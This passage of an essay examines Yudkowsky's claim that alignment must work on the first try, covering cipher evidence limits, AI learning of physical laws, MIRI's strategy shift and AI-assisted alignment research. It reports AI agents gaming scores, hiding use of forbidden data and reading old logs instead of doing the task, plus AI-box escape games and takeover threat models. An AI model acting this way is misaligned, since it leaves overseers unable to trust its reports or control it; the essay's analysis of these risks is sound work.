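Codebreaking supports Yudkowsky much better, because a very short message can contain all the evidence needed to break the code. In 1949, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how short the message can be.

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet always stands for some other letter. The alphabet can be rearranged in 26! ways, or about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so picking out the right key takes

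log<sub>2</sub>(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits

A letter chosen at random carries about 4.7 bits of information. A letter of English carries only about 1.5, because so much of any text is predictable. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is called redundancy, and it is what gives a wrong key away, since a wrong key nearly always produces gibberish. Dividing the size of the key by the redundancy gives

88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

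Shannon called this the unicity distance. A message much longer than this usually has only one sensible reading, while a much shorter one has many. As a rough average:

| Length of the message | Wrong keys that would still give plausible English |
|---|---|
| 10 letters | about 10<sup>17</sup> |
| 20 letters | about 20 million |
| 28 letters | fewer than one |
| 40 letters | about a trillionth |

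A computer testing a billion keys a second would need about 13 billion years to try every key to a simple substitution cipher. People solve these puzzles over breakfast by guessing that the most common symbol stands for E and looking for short words. The coded message already contains enough evidence to find the key, so the solver only needs a good way to search.

Caledonian2's objection applies here too. Twenty-eight letters are enough only if the reader already knows English, and the 3.2 bits per letter measure that knowledge. A reader who had never seen a human language would find no reading more plausible than another.

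In the autumn of 2026, people using AI solved dozens of old ciphers. One was an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, about two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), the engineer Carter Church decoded it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in six hours, knowing "very little" about codebreaking or the period. Church gave the model one blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal, and the model transcribed the marks and broke the code, jobs usually done by different specialists, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026).

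Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. He expected some of the rest to stay unsolved for years because there is less data to help with them. We would expect this from Shannon's calculation, since better reasoning solves only the messages that contain enough evidence.

People can also accept a reading of a short cipher too soon. Schneier (2026) reported in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. The first commenter on the post linked to a purported refutation. The cipher is only two lines long, so it may have several fluent solutions.

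These ciphers show that information can lie in plain view for two centuries before anybody extracts it, but the delay doesn't mean that extracting it was beyond human ability. Church said that the traditional methods work but are slow, and that historians had more important problems to solve. Church sees persistence as AI's main contribution.

### Learning the law from orbits

Physics is harder than codebreaking in one respect, because nobody supplies the language in advance. Programs have still found physical laws in measurements. BBC Science Focus describes a 2009 Cornell University program that learned Newton's second law from the motion of a pendulum. Researchers usually helped such programs by specifying the form a law should take.

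In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a network that had much less help of this kind. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict where planets would go next. It had 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

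The researchers then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law or only the shapes of orbits. They trained it further on a small number of examples of the force on a planet and had it estimate the force elsewhere. This should have been easy if it had been using Newton's law, but its estimates were poor. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted the estimates, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m<sub>1</sub>)), where m<sub>1</sub> is one of the two masses, so the force did not depend on distance. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

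The same researchers saw something similar in the board game Othello. When they used a trained network to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves. The network had learned what it needed to predict moves, just as a network can continue an ellipse without having learned anything about force.

They also gave three leading language models of mid-2025 some orbits with 450 positions each and the force at ten of those positions, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models' estimates for the other positions were mostly poor. The models could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they didn't recognize that it applied. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

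*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains why the orbit network failed. The earlier team had divided space into 7,000 strips in each direction and given each strip an arbitrary label, so the network had to learn which strips were neighbours, and it never did so accurately. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added a little noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

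The network then learned orbits properly, but which theory it learned depended on how much of the past it could see. The researchers checked this by searching its internal activity for the force on the planet and for the dimensions of the ellipse. The figures are R<sup>2</sup> again:

| Positions the network could see | Force on the planet | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| The last 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
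| The last 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given a hundred positions fitted an ellipse to the orbit, much as Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits have that shape. Two positions showed too little of the curve to fit an ellipse, and the network given only those computed the force instead. It found the deeper law, although its predictions were less accurate than those of the network with more data.

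This partly supports Yudkowsky, because two positions are enough to predict a third if the learner makes the right assumptions, while 20 billion tokens were not enough for a learner that made the wrong ones. But the researchers chose a window of two because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more. They also knew to look for force inside the network, which never output a law itself. The apple was supposed to illustrate whether a machine could choose the right assumptions without knowing the answer.

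### Machines that have read only old books

Another way to test this is to train a model only on material written up to a certain date and see whether it can make later discoveries. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed using a cutoff of 1911 and seeing whether the model could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes two attempts at models of this sort. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one only on text from before 1900. He then told it about observations that had puzzled physicists, such as light knocking electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment with a lift. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It mostly failed, producing sentences that sounded like old physics but didn't follow the reasoning.

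Nick Levine and colleagues trained another model on text from before 1930. It could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because old documents often have wrong dates and scanned collections mix periods. Such leaks would make even a success hard to interpret. Failures are also hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1900 than a modern model trains on, and Hla's model may have failed because it was generally weak.

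In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from the same fact as Yudkowsky, that Einstein had very little data. Zahavy argues that Einstein therefore can't have found his theory by generalising from observations, and can't have deduced it either, because it rests on new premises. On this view, Einstein must have used a third kind of reasoning, abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis that would explain what one sees. Zahavy thinks that language models could do the deductive work if someone gave them Einstein's premises, but that their structure prevents them from inventing the premises.

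Yudkowsky takes Einstein's success as a sign of how much a mind can do with little evidence, and Zahavy as a sign of what language models lack. Both can be right, since Yudkowsky was writing about a superintelligence of no particular design. But Zahavy's claim about structure is stronger than the evidence for it, because a single case from 1915 can show that abduction matters without showing that no amount of training could produce it.

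### When thinking is not enough

Whether a better mind could solve a problem quickly depends on what is delaying the solution. In mathematics, the delay nearly always comes from the thinking required. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth external force. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. Mathematicians had worked on the question for generations, and answering it required no measurements.

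The proof, however, is about equations that treat a fluid as perfectly smooth. Real water consists of molecules, and only experiments can show how far it follows the equations in extreme conditions. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, objects to the common inference that once AI has solved a famous problem in mathematics, physics must be next. Theories of quantum gravity, which aim to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics, also need experiments, but they are hard to test because physicists expect the effects of quantum gravity to become strong only at about 10<sup>15</sup> times the energy of the largest particle collider. A superintelligence might find a cleverer test, but it would still have to carry the test out.

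One of titotal's readers gave an example from astronomy. People can tell from a distant star's light what the star is made of and whether planets circle it, but not where the islands are on one of those planets. Thinking longer about the same light wouldn't help if the light carries no trace of the islands.

Other problems are slow because of the computing they need. Describing n quantum particles with two possible states each takes up to 2<sup>n</sup> numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A mind could know the laws of physics perfectly and still be unable to calculate what they imply for a particular piece of matter.

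A cipher can be hard to solve because it takes thought, because there is too little evidence, or because it takes too much computation. A simple substitution cipher of a hundred letters needs only thought. If the message has ten letters, it doesn't contain enough evidence to solve it, however clever the solver. Modern ciphers often have keys of 128 bits. By Shannon's calculation, 40 letters of English contain enough evidence to identify such a key, but there are about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible keys, and trying them all would take ten trillion years at a billion billion a second. A better mind might still help by finding a shortcut, since nobody has proved that none exists.

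In Yudkowsky's story, the humans get past the limits of measurement by reading a few physics papers on the aliens' internet, and they learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did. A real AI would have this advantage from the start. titotal admits that no real system would be as short of data as one with two pictures, and that the limits of that two-picture system are unlikely to reassure anyone.

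Handlers may also misjudge how much evidence an AI has. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, tests AI agents in simulated worlds whose hidden rules they have to discover by experiment. In early runs, the researchers left old logs and shared folders where the agents could access them, and some agents tried to look through previous attempts instead of working out the rules themselves.

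However fast the AI thinks, it still has to wait for an experiment to learn anything that no one has measured yet. The humans in the story face the same limit. They spend about a century of their time on the alien counterpart of protein folding, but then they have to send instructions to laboratories and trick someone into mixing the contents of some vials. Until the machines they design exist, they can act in the aliens' world only at the aliens' speed.

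One commenter in 2008 saw this as the place to stop an escaping AI. The authorities could watch every laboratory, X-ray the post for beakers, and guard agar, the jelly used to grow bacteria, as strictly as plutonium. Another replied that this would end 99 per cent of the world's research on bacteria.

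## Why attempt alignment if it looks impossible?

Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence that wasn't hostile, rather than contain a hostile one by, say, watching every laboratory. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* he told readers that "building a Friendly AI is impossible" but that they shouldn't panic, and he kept working on it.

Yudkowsky's view of nature partly explains why he favors attempting alignment even if it looks impossible. If the difficulty of alignment, like that of the plague, isn't matched to human ability, then people's need for a solution is no evidence that they can find one, and they will suffer the consequences of failure however hard the problem was. But in a neutral universe, a frightening problem isn't necessarily insoluble. Someone who can't tell whether a problem is beyond them may have to work on it to find out.

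### An empty search

In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky distinguishes two meanings of "impossible". The first is that there is a mathematical proof that a thing can't be done, given certain assumptions. For example, people understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them will run forever. The second is "I can't see any way to do that", which means only that the speaker has thought about it and not found a way. Yudkowsky says he had always used the word in the second sense.

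A search for a solution may fail because none exists or because the searcher doesn't yet understand the subject. A few years of study can provide that understanding, but people who have already called a problem impossible seldom study it for that long.

Yudkowsky draws his evidence from his own career. When he first took up AI, he imagined that it would take forty years and millions of programmers. In 1998 Brian Atkins, who had just sold an internet company, asked him whether a team of reasonable size could build the AI he had described. Yudkowsky said it would take thirty years and a Manhattan Project. A year or two later he thought a small organisation could make a start, and he founded his institute on that basis with Atkins's money. He calls the strategy "entirely wrong", but the problem had come to look smaller. His total workload still grew, because he kept taking on problems he had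 once dismissed, including Friendly AI.

All this shows that a problem can come to look easier, but a problem that looks easier may be no closer to being solved. The later record of the institute, now called MIRI, is discouraging. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", according to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update.

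The essay also misjudged how people would build AI. Yudkowsky called it a common mistake to respond to a problem you don't know how to solve by imagining something really big to throw at it. That approach has worked rather well for making AI capable. Companies have trained enormous networks with vast computing power, and they still have no precise theory of how those networks work. But a safe superintelligence may need such a theory.

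A commenter under the essay gave the opposite account of the history of science. Philosophers spent centuries on "impossible" problems, and science began when some of them turned to problems they had a chance of solving. Solving those eventually led to solutions for most of the impossible ones too. This is a good argument for starting with easier problems if there is time to work up to the hard one.

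### Setting out to win

Yudkowsky ranks three ways of facing a hard problem. *Tsuyoku naritai*, Japanese for "I want to become stronger", is a resolve to keep improving. *Isshokenmei* is a desperate effort, made as if one's life depended on it. He ranks the extraordinary effort above both, which means trying things that nobody taught you and that other people may not understand.

*Make an Extraordinary Effort* gives the example of lifting a truck. Almost anyone can lift more than usual by straining for thirty seconds, but getting a truck off the ground requires doing something out of the ordinary. The essay warns that this is also more dangerous. Straining too hard may tear a muscle, while a creative idea that goes wrong could blow up the truck and the people standing near it.

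In the same essay, he complains about people who called Friendly AI futile because powerful corporations would build the first AIs and care only about profit. He says that if he believed this, he would look for a way to change it. He expected a small, privately funded team to build AI in something like a basement, so the survival of the species would depend on whether a few people out of six billion could think a little unconventionally. He saw "a kind of awful justice" in that, though by his own account of nature, any such justice would be an accident. The people he was answering turned out to be right about the corporations, but that doesn't make the work futile.

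Yudkowsky tells people to shut up and do the impossible when even an extraordinary effort produces only a list of wacky ideas, none of them good enough. In an earlier essay, *Trying to Try*, posted on 1 October 2008, he distinguishes setting out to do something from setting out to try. A person who only wants to have tried to make a million dollars can spend a spare dollar on a lottery ticket. People can easily believe they did their best with the resources available, because they also decide which resources are available. A person who wants the million dollars has to ask what it would take, which may be three times their savings.

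One commenter objected that half-hearted trying is often sensible. He had tried to become a historian and failed, then succeeded in mathematics, and he thought it would have been dumb to give up sleep for history. Yudkowsky would probably agree, since he says that most people should stick to the possible and that knowing when to lose hope is an important skill.

Another commenter, writing as a mechanical engineer, defended trying because failed attempts provide information. The second rocket may blow up just as the first did, but this time somebody has set up a receiver to record the telemetry. The commenter noted that a person who never tries to write a general AI has no failure to learn from. Engineers normally make progress this way, and it works as long as they are a safe distance from the rocket when it explodes.

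A person can intend to win without expecting to. Yudkowsky says that raising one's estimate of success would accomplish nothing, because people who are sure the universe is fair enough to reward them may hardly try. He adds that people who are sure they will lose give up after a few bad ideas. He wants people to keep the reasons for failure "in full view" while intending to succeed, because anyone who forgets why a problem is hard will accept a false solution. Someone who can state exactly why it is impossible is often close to solving it.

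He illustrates this with a game he played five times. He took the part of an AI confined to a computer and tried, in conversation, to persuade another player to let it out. He won the first two games, with $10 and $20 at stake. People then offered him thousands of dollars, and he played three more, winning one and losing two.

The games show very little. He won three of five, so his underlying chance of winning could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can examine how he won. The games do suggest that people who feel certain they could never give in are sometimes wrong. But a man playing an AI for small stakes is a poor model of a superintelligence facing trained handlers, and the result could mislead in either direction.

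People often suggested to Yudkowsky that a community of untrustworthy AIs could keep one another in check, or that handlers could lock an AI in a box. He answers that Friendly AI is impossible, so anyone whose solution takes only ordinary effort has probably missed the difficulty.

This is a fair reason for suspicion, but it can't refute a proposal. He defines "impossible" to mean that he sees no way to do it, and someone else may have seen one. He says that describing the flaw in each proposal would take too long, so readers have to trust his search. He had also just said that he overestimated the difficulty of almost every important problem he met in AI.

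### Solving it first, or building it first

A week before demanding that people attempt the impossible, Yudkowsky advised them never to step on ground that might hide a landmine. The two are consistent if the attempt consists of thinking and the forbidden step is switching on an AI. In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he says that instead of writing code he had worked on better theories and prepared for the possibility that someone else would have to take over.

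But someone eventually has to decide that the theory is good enough to use, and a person who has spent years refusing to accept defeat may not be the best judge of that.

In a second comment, Legg explained why he expected someone to build a powerful AI before anyone had solved Friendliness. He wrote that Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, was working on a harder version of the problem, and allowed itself fewer methods. He also reported that most AI researchers he talked to thought worrying about safety was nuts. If one of them was going to start a superintelligence anyway, he would prefer a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He concluded that people should make the first powerful AI as safe as they could, since a provably safe design would be useless if an earlier AI had already killed everyone.

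The commenter who saw no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner, whom Legg addressed as Vladimir, allowed an exception. If a design had a known chance of going well, say 1 per cent, and doom was otherwise 99.9 per cent certain, people should launch it. Launching would raise the chance of survival from 0.1 to 1 per cent. But if doom was only 90 per cent certain, the same launch would cut it from 10 per cent to 1. Legg and Vladimir therefore agreed about the principle but disagreed about how much anyone knew. People on a project who fear its rivals will find it easy to believe that doom is certain unless they launch.

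Yudkowsky answered by returning to nature's neutrality. He compared the problem to a "sheer blank wall" that people either get over or don't, however much time they have. He told Legg that nobody can see what the problem requires while keeping track of rivals and the time left. He also said builders could not add Friendliness to an AI later, so a head start on another kind of AI would not be a head start on a Friendly one.

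Yudkowsky's reply explains why hurrying doesn't make the problem easier, but it doesn't answer Legg's worry about timing, because a rival's launch would still end the attempt to solve it. Another commenter doubted that success is all-or-nothing and expected a range of better and worse outcomes. In that case, a partial solution that arrives in time could be worth more than a complete one that arrives too late.

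As Legg forecast, several companies, including the one he later co-founded, built powerful AI before anyone had solved alignment. His advice is harder to judge, because people who build AI to make the first one safer also give their rivals a reason to hurry.

### The missing number

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he didn't know how to answer people who asked how likely it was that anyone could build a Friendly AI. He said the chance wasn't zero, but it depended heavily on his own choices and on things nobody had thought of, so any estimate would be "wildly unstable".

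This looks odd from someone who thinks probability theory governs all sound reasoning. A standard argument for consistent probabilities uses bets. Suppose a person thinks it 60 per cent likely that someone will build a Friendly AI this century and also 60 per cent likely that nobody will. They should be willing to pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 in the first case, and $60 for one that pays $100 in the second. They would then spend $120 and win $100 whichever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

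Yudkowsky had already addressed this in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, another 2008 essay. He holds that the laws of probability always apply but are often too hard for people to compute. A baseball player catches a ball without working out any numbers and would do worse by stopping to calculate, and Yudkowsky would rather catch the ball than be consistent. He advises against turning a gut feeling into a number, because the number looks more reliable than the feeling.

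Yudkowsky's example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A conference speaker had estimated at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the papers showing it was safe contained an error, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that, if they did, the collider would destroy the world. Together these give a chance of at least 1 in a million. Yudkowsky objected that no calculation had produced either number, and that no further physics paper could lower them.

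He admitted his attitude was inconsistent. A lottery machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider did. Yet he didn't think he could make a million statements as safe as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He preferred to live with the inconsistency until he saw a way to become more accurate.

So a Bayesian can refuse to give a number without abandoning the theory. But refusing makes his judgement harder for others to check, because they can't score a forecaster who never gives a number.

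When Yudkowsky was deciding in 2008 whether to attempt alignment, the exact chance of success hardly mattered. If some people must give their careers to work that might save billions of lives, the work is worth doing unless its chance of success is tiny. The chance matters more in a choice between solving alignment and stopping AI development, because somebody has to judge which is more likely to work.

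### From solving the problem to stopping the race

By late 2021 Yudkowsky had become much more pessimistic. He wrote that he didn't see "a way out through hard work alone", and that people could only hope and prepare for a miracle that proved part of his view wrong.

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that humanity should try to "die with dignity". According to the summary in a reply titled *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he claimed that humanity was very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody had a plan that could plausibly work. He argued that people should still do whatever most improved the log odds of survival, and that thinking in terms of dignity would help them do it.

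The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. Measuring progress in log odds treats every doubling of the odds as equal. Going from 1 chance in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts about as much as going from 50 per cent to 67 per cent, although the second step saves far more lives on average. The measure makes sense if many people each contribute a doubling, since ten doublings would turn 1 chance in 1,000 into slightly better than even.

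In *Trying to Try*, Yudkowsky had warned that people who aim to maximise their chance of success, instead of aiming to succeed, soon persuade themselves that they have maximised it. By 2022 he was recommending a similar aim. The reply accepted his grim odds for the sake of argument but found the talk of dignity depressing and unlikely to help. The "outs" in its title are a card-game term for the cards that could still let a losing player win.

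MIRI's 2024 update said alignment was very unlikely to succeed in time, so MIRI made its main aim an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. The public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI didn't think this plan was likely to work either, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. Yudkowsky could make this kind of comparison without inventing any figures.

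In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares add that they think humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of ability. They would first make people more intelligent, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those people. Yudkowsky had already written in December 2002 that he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, but that too few people cared enough to fund it.

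In a 2023 article in *TIME*, Yudkowsky had already called for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) described the objective as persuading major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the pause would have to last long enough for the world to find a realistic way forward. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in a book for general readers, which relies heavily on the claim that alignment must work on the first try.

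His 2008 landmine rule had become a policy for the whole world. An enforceable global halt also looks impossible, so in a sense he was still following his own advice and had only changed which impossible thing to attempt. He still doesn't think a permanent halt would be safe or good, since MIRI says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built a superintelligence.

In another footnote, Lisa, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities. She argued that research was still what MIRI did best and that it should run more experiments on questions such as how regulators could measure safety.

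A commenter under the update answered Yudkowsky with essentially his own argument from 2008. The commenter estimated that only ten or twenty people had tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic ideas. If everyone in a field is searching in the same wrong place, as physicists were when they looked for the ether, the problem will seem impossible to all of them. The objection is reasonable, but a sudden breakthrough would help only if it came before the deadline.

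### A hundred and fifty attempts

In 2026, AI agents made quick progress on some alignment problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the task of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, with two to seven billion parameters. These included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests.

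Five agents worked on each failure at once. An agent read the research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. Then it tried again, for up to two days. The score on each test was

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

so a model that improved from 60 to 90 per cent would have closed three quarters of the gap to perfection. The agents had to raise the geometric mean over several tests. Closing 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and 10 per cent on a third gives only 43 per cent by this measure, and failing to improve on any one of them gives zero. This discouraged methods that worked on a single test.

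Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the humans addressed. But the humans had to submit a method without seeing its score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On average, the agents needed more than six hours of trial and error to overtake the best human idea. Their advantage may therefore owe as much to repeated attempts as to research ability.

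The agents mostly didn't make what Yudkowsky would call an extraordinary effort. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods used one published technique, which they kept refining. Ordinary methods can achieve a lot when a failed attempt wastes only half an hour of computing.

Some of the work went beyond small models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This gives some reason to hope that weaker AI can help align stronger AI. It doesn't answer MIRI's pessimism, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that existing tests can measure. Anthropic notes that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a test yet. It also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

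A monitor also found cheating in 2.4 per cent of the agents' 1,601 runs, which Chen and colleagues excluded. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others hid that they had trained on forbidden data. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of similar work by the Arcadia Impact alignment team, describes a researcher who knew the task well but still missed that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the score. The team found out later by reading the logs, while there was still time to rerun the experiment.

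## How much of the first-try claim is about reality, and how much about AI?

The Arcadia team could rerun its experiment because the failure had done no lasting harm. According to the first-try claim, people who build a misaligned superintelligence won't get to rerun anything. Yudkowsky never set the claim out as a formal argument in 2008, but his writings from that time supply five premises for it:

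1. The laws of nature take no account of whether people survive.
2. Extinction is irreversible.
3. Nobody has matched the difficulty of people's challenges to their ability.
4. A misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction or something as final.
5. No earlier failure that people survive will teach them enough to prevent that one.

If all five premises are true, alignment has to work the first time it is tried on a superintelligence, and nobody can practise enough beforehand. The table shows where Yudkowsky supports each premise and whether it would also hold for an asteroid or an engineered plague.

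| Premise | Where Yudkowsky supports it | Large asteroid | Engineered plague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Neutral laws | *Beyond the Reach of God* and the essays on evolution | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Irreversible extinction | Taken for granted throughout | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Uncalibrated challenges | *Beyond the Reach of God* and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The danger would be final | *My Naturalistic Awakening*, *That Alien Message* and the 2008 book chapter | If it is big enough | If it is deadly enough and spreads everywhere |
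| 5. Survivable failures don't teach enough | Asserted in *What I Think, If Not Why*, argued in the 2008 book chapter | Mostly no | Partly |

The general premises are true of an asteroid. Its path doesn't depend on who is in the way, nobody would be left to recover from a big enough impact, and its size has nothing to do with how good people are at building rockets. But we can't infer from these premises whether an asteroid is coming, or whether a superintelligence would kill anyone. We can imagine a world where the laws of nature are neutral and extinction is permanent, but every sufficiently intelligent machine is harmless.

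The premise that nobody set a problem's difficulty is weaker than it sounds, because it also means the problem may be far easier than people fear. Scurvy, for example, killed sailors for centuries even though lemons cure it. Yudkowsky allows for something similar in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, where he writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook of simple, reliable methods from a hundred years in the future.

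Asteroids differ most from AI in how much people can learn safely. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres across, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. A much larger asteroid would be harder to move, but it would obey the same mechanics, and observing it wouldn't change its behaviour.

A plague is an intermediate case. Doctors learn a lot from ordinary outbreaks, but somebody could design a virus unlike any they have seen.

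### What a second attempt is worth

Suppose that each attempt at something succeeds with probability p, and that after a failure people can simply try again. The chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 97 per cent. If the first failure is fatal, only the first attempt counts, and the chance is 50 per cent. Even a poor method will usually succeed if people can keep trying. A method that works 10 per cent of the time has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. With a single attempt, a 97 per cent chance of success requires a method that is 97 per cent reliable.

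This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which real ones seldom are. People usually learn from a failure, so the next attempt has a better chance and being able to retry helps even more. But if all five attempts depend on the same undiscovered mistake, they will all fail, and the extra four don't help.

When there are several lethal hazards, people have to survive every one of them. If they face ten, each with a 90 per cent chance of survival, they get through all ten with probability

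0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35

or 35 per cent. Raising that to 90 per cent would take about a 99 per cent chance of surviving each hazard.

This helps to explain why Yudkowsky, in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), wanted a Friendly AI that could modify itself a billion times in a row with a guarantee that its values would stay the same. If each change had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting those values, they would survive all the changes only about 37 per cent of the time. No practical amount of testing could show that the risk per change was lower than that, so he looked for something closer to proof. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that nobody repairs errors. An AI that still had the right values would have a reason to check its own changes and undo the bad ones.

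This arithmetic isn't specific to AI, and it doesn't establish how high p is. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith gives the example of drinking from a new bottle of water. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker couldn't learn from the mistake, but people drink anyway because the bottle is almost certainly safe. Having only one attempt is frightening when there is good reason to think it will fail.

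Practice on weaker systems can improve the chance that the only attempt at a lethal system succeeds, though it can't provide a second attempt. Most of the dispute about the first-try claim is over how much this practice helps.

### Bostrom's warning about trial and error

Six years before Yudkowsky's essays, Bostrom made the general part of the argument in *Existential Risks* (2002), without a thought experiment about God or physics. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would destroy intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. The second half covers outcomes where people survive but never regain control of their future.

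For such risks, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People have learned to manage car accidents, earthquakes and epidemics by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and doing better next time. That approach can't work for a disaster with no next time, so people have to foresee it and pay to prevent it.

This follows from the definition, so it is true of every existential risk, including very unlikely ones. Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk is the possibility, which caused some concern before the first atomic test in 1945, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to act on what they know at the time. The physicists had only one atmosphere and couldn't practise on a smaller one, so they relied on calculations based on nuclear reactions they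 had measured in the laboratory. In this case, those survivable experiments had taught them enough.

He also listed ways humanity might suddenly die out, very roughly in order of likelihood. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation that people might be living in, and just ahead of an engineered disease. His example of such a superintelligence was a machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. He wrote that this assumes the machine's intelligence would give it the power to do so, and he didn't argue for that assumption there.

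His entry on disease includes a failure that harmed no people. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The accident warned people about what genetic engineering could do to smallpox. Bostrom was troubled that the researchers quickly published their work, because attackers could learn from it as well as defenders.

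### The case about AI itself

Yudkowsky argued for the premises about AI in a 2008 book chapter that compares the speed of machines with that of nerve cells. He opened a draft of the chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it" (Yudkowsky, 2006).

To support the premise that people can't learn enough from survivable failures, he tells a story, which may be a legend, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network also correctly classified photographs they had held back from training, but the army then found that it didn't work. All the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and all those without came from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing it on the held-back photographs couldn't reveal this, because they had the same flaw.

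Yudkowsky then imagines an AI that learns to value smiling faces. While it is weak, it gets the most smiles by making people happy, so it passes every test. Once it is powerful enough, it can get far more by covering everything within reach with microscopic pictures of smiles. It can reach this point without having lied to anyone or changed its goal. The goal was wrong from the start, but the error didn't affect the AI's behaviour until it had enough power to act differently.

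Any competent tester could have found the fault in the tank network by photographing a tank on a sunny day. The comparison supports the first-try claim only if nobody can safely test an AI under the condition that matters, which is having the power to defeat everyone.

To support the idea that an AI might reach that power quickly, Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out, but if it leads to 1.0006, the process keeps growing. These averages differ by only about 0.12 per cent, yet after ten thousand rounds the process would be about 400 times weaker in the first case and 400 times stronger in the second. The comparison shows that a small change can have a very large effect, but it can't show where AI stands relative to the threshold.

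One reader, commenting in 2026 on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, pointed out that the 2008 chapter takes no firm view on how fast an AI would improve. The chapter stresses that people must be able to cope with the fastest plausible case. Preparing for that case is sensible when planning for something irreversible, but it doesn't make the fastest case the likely one.

### From "first try" to "first critical try"

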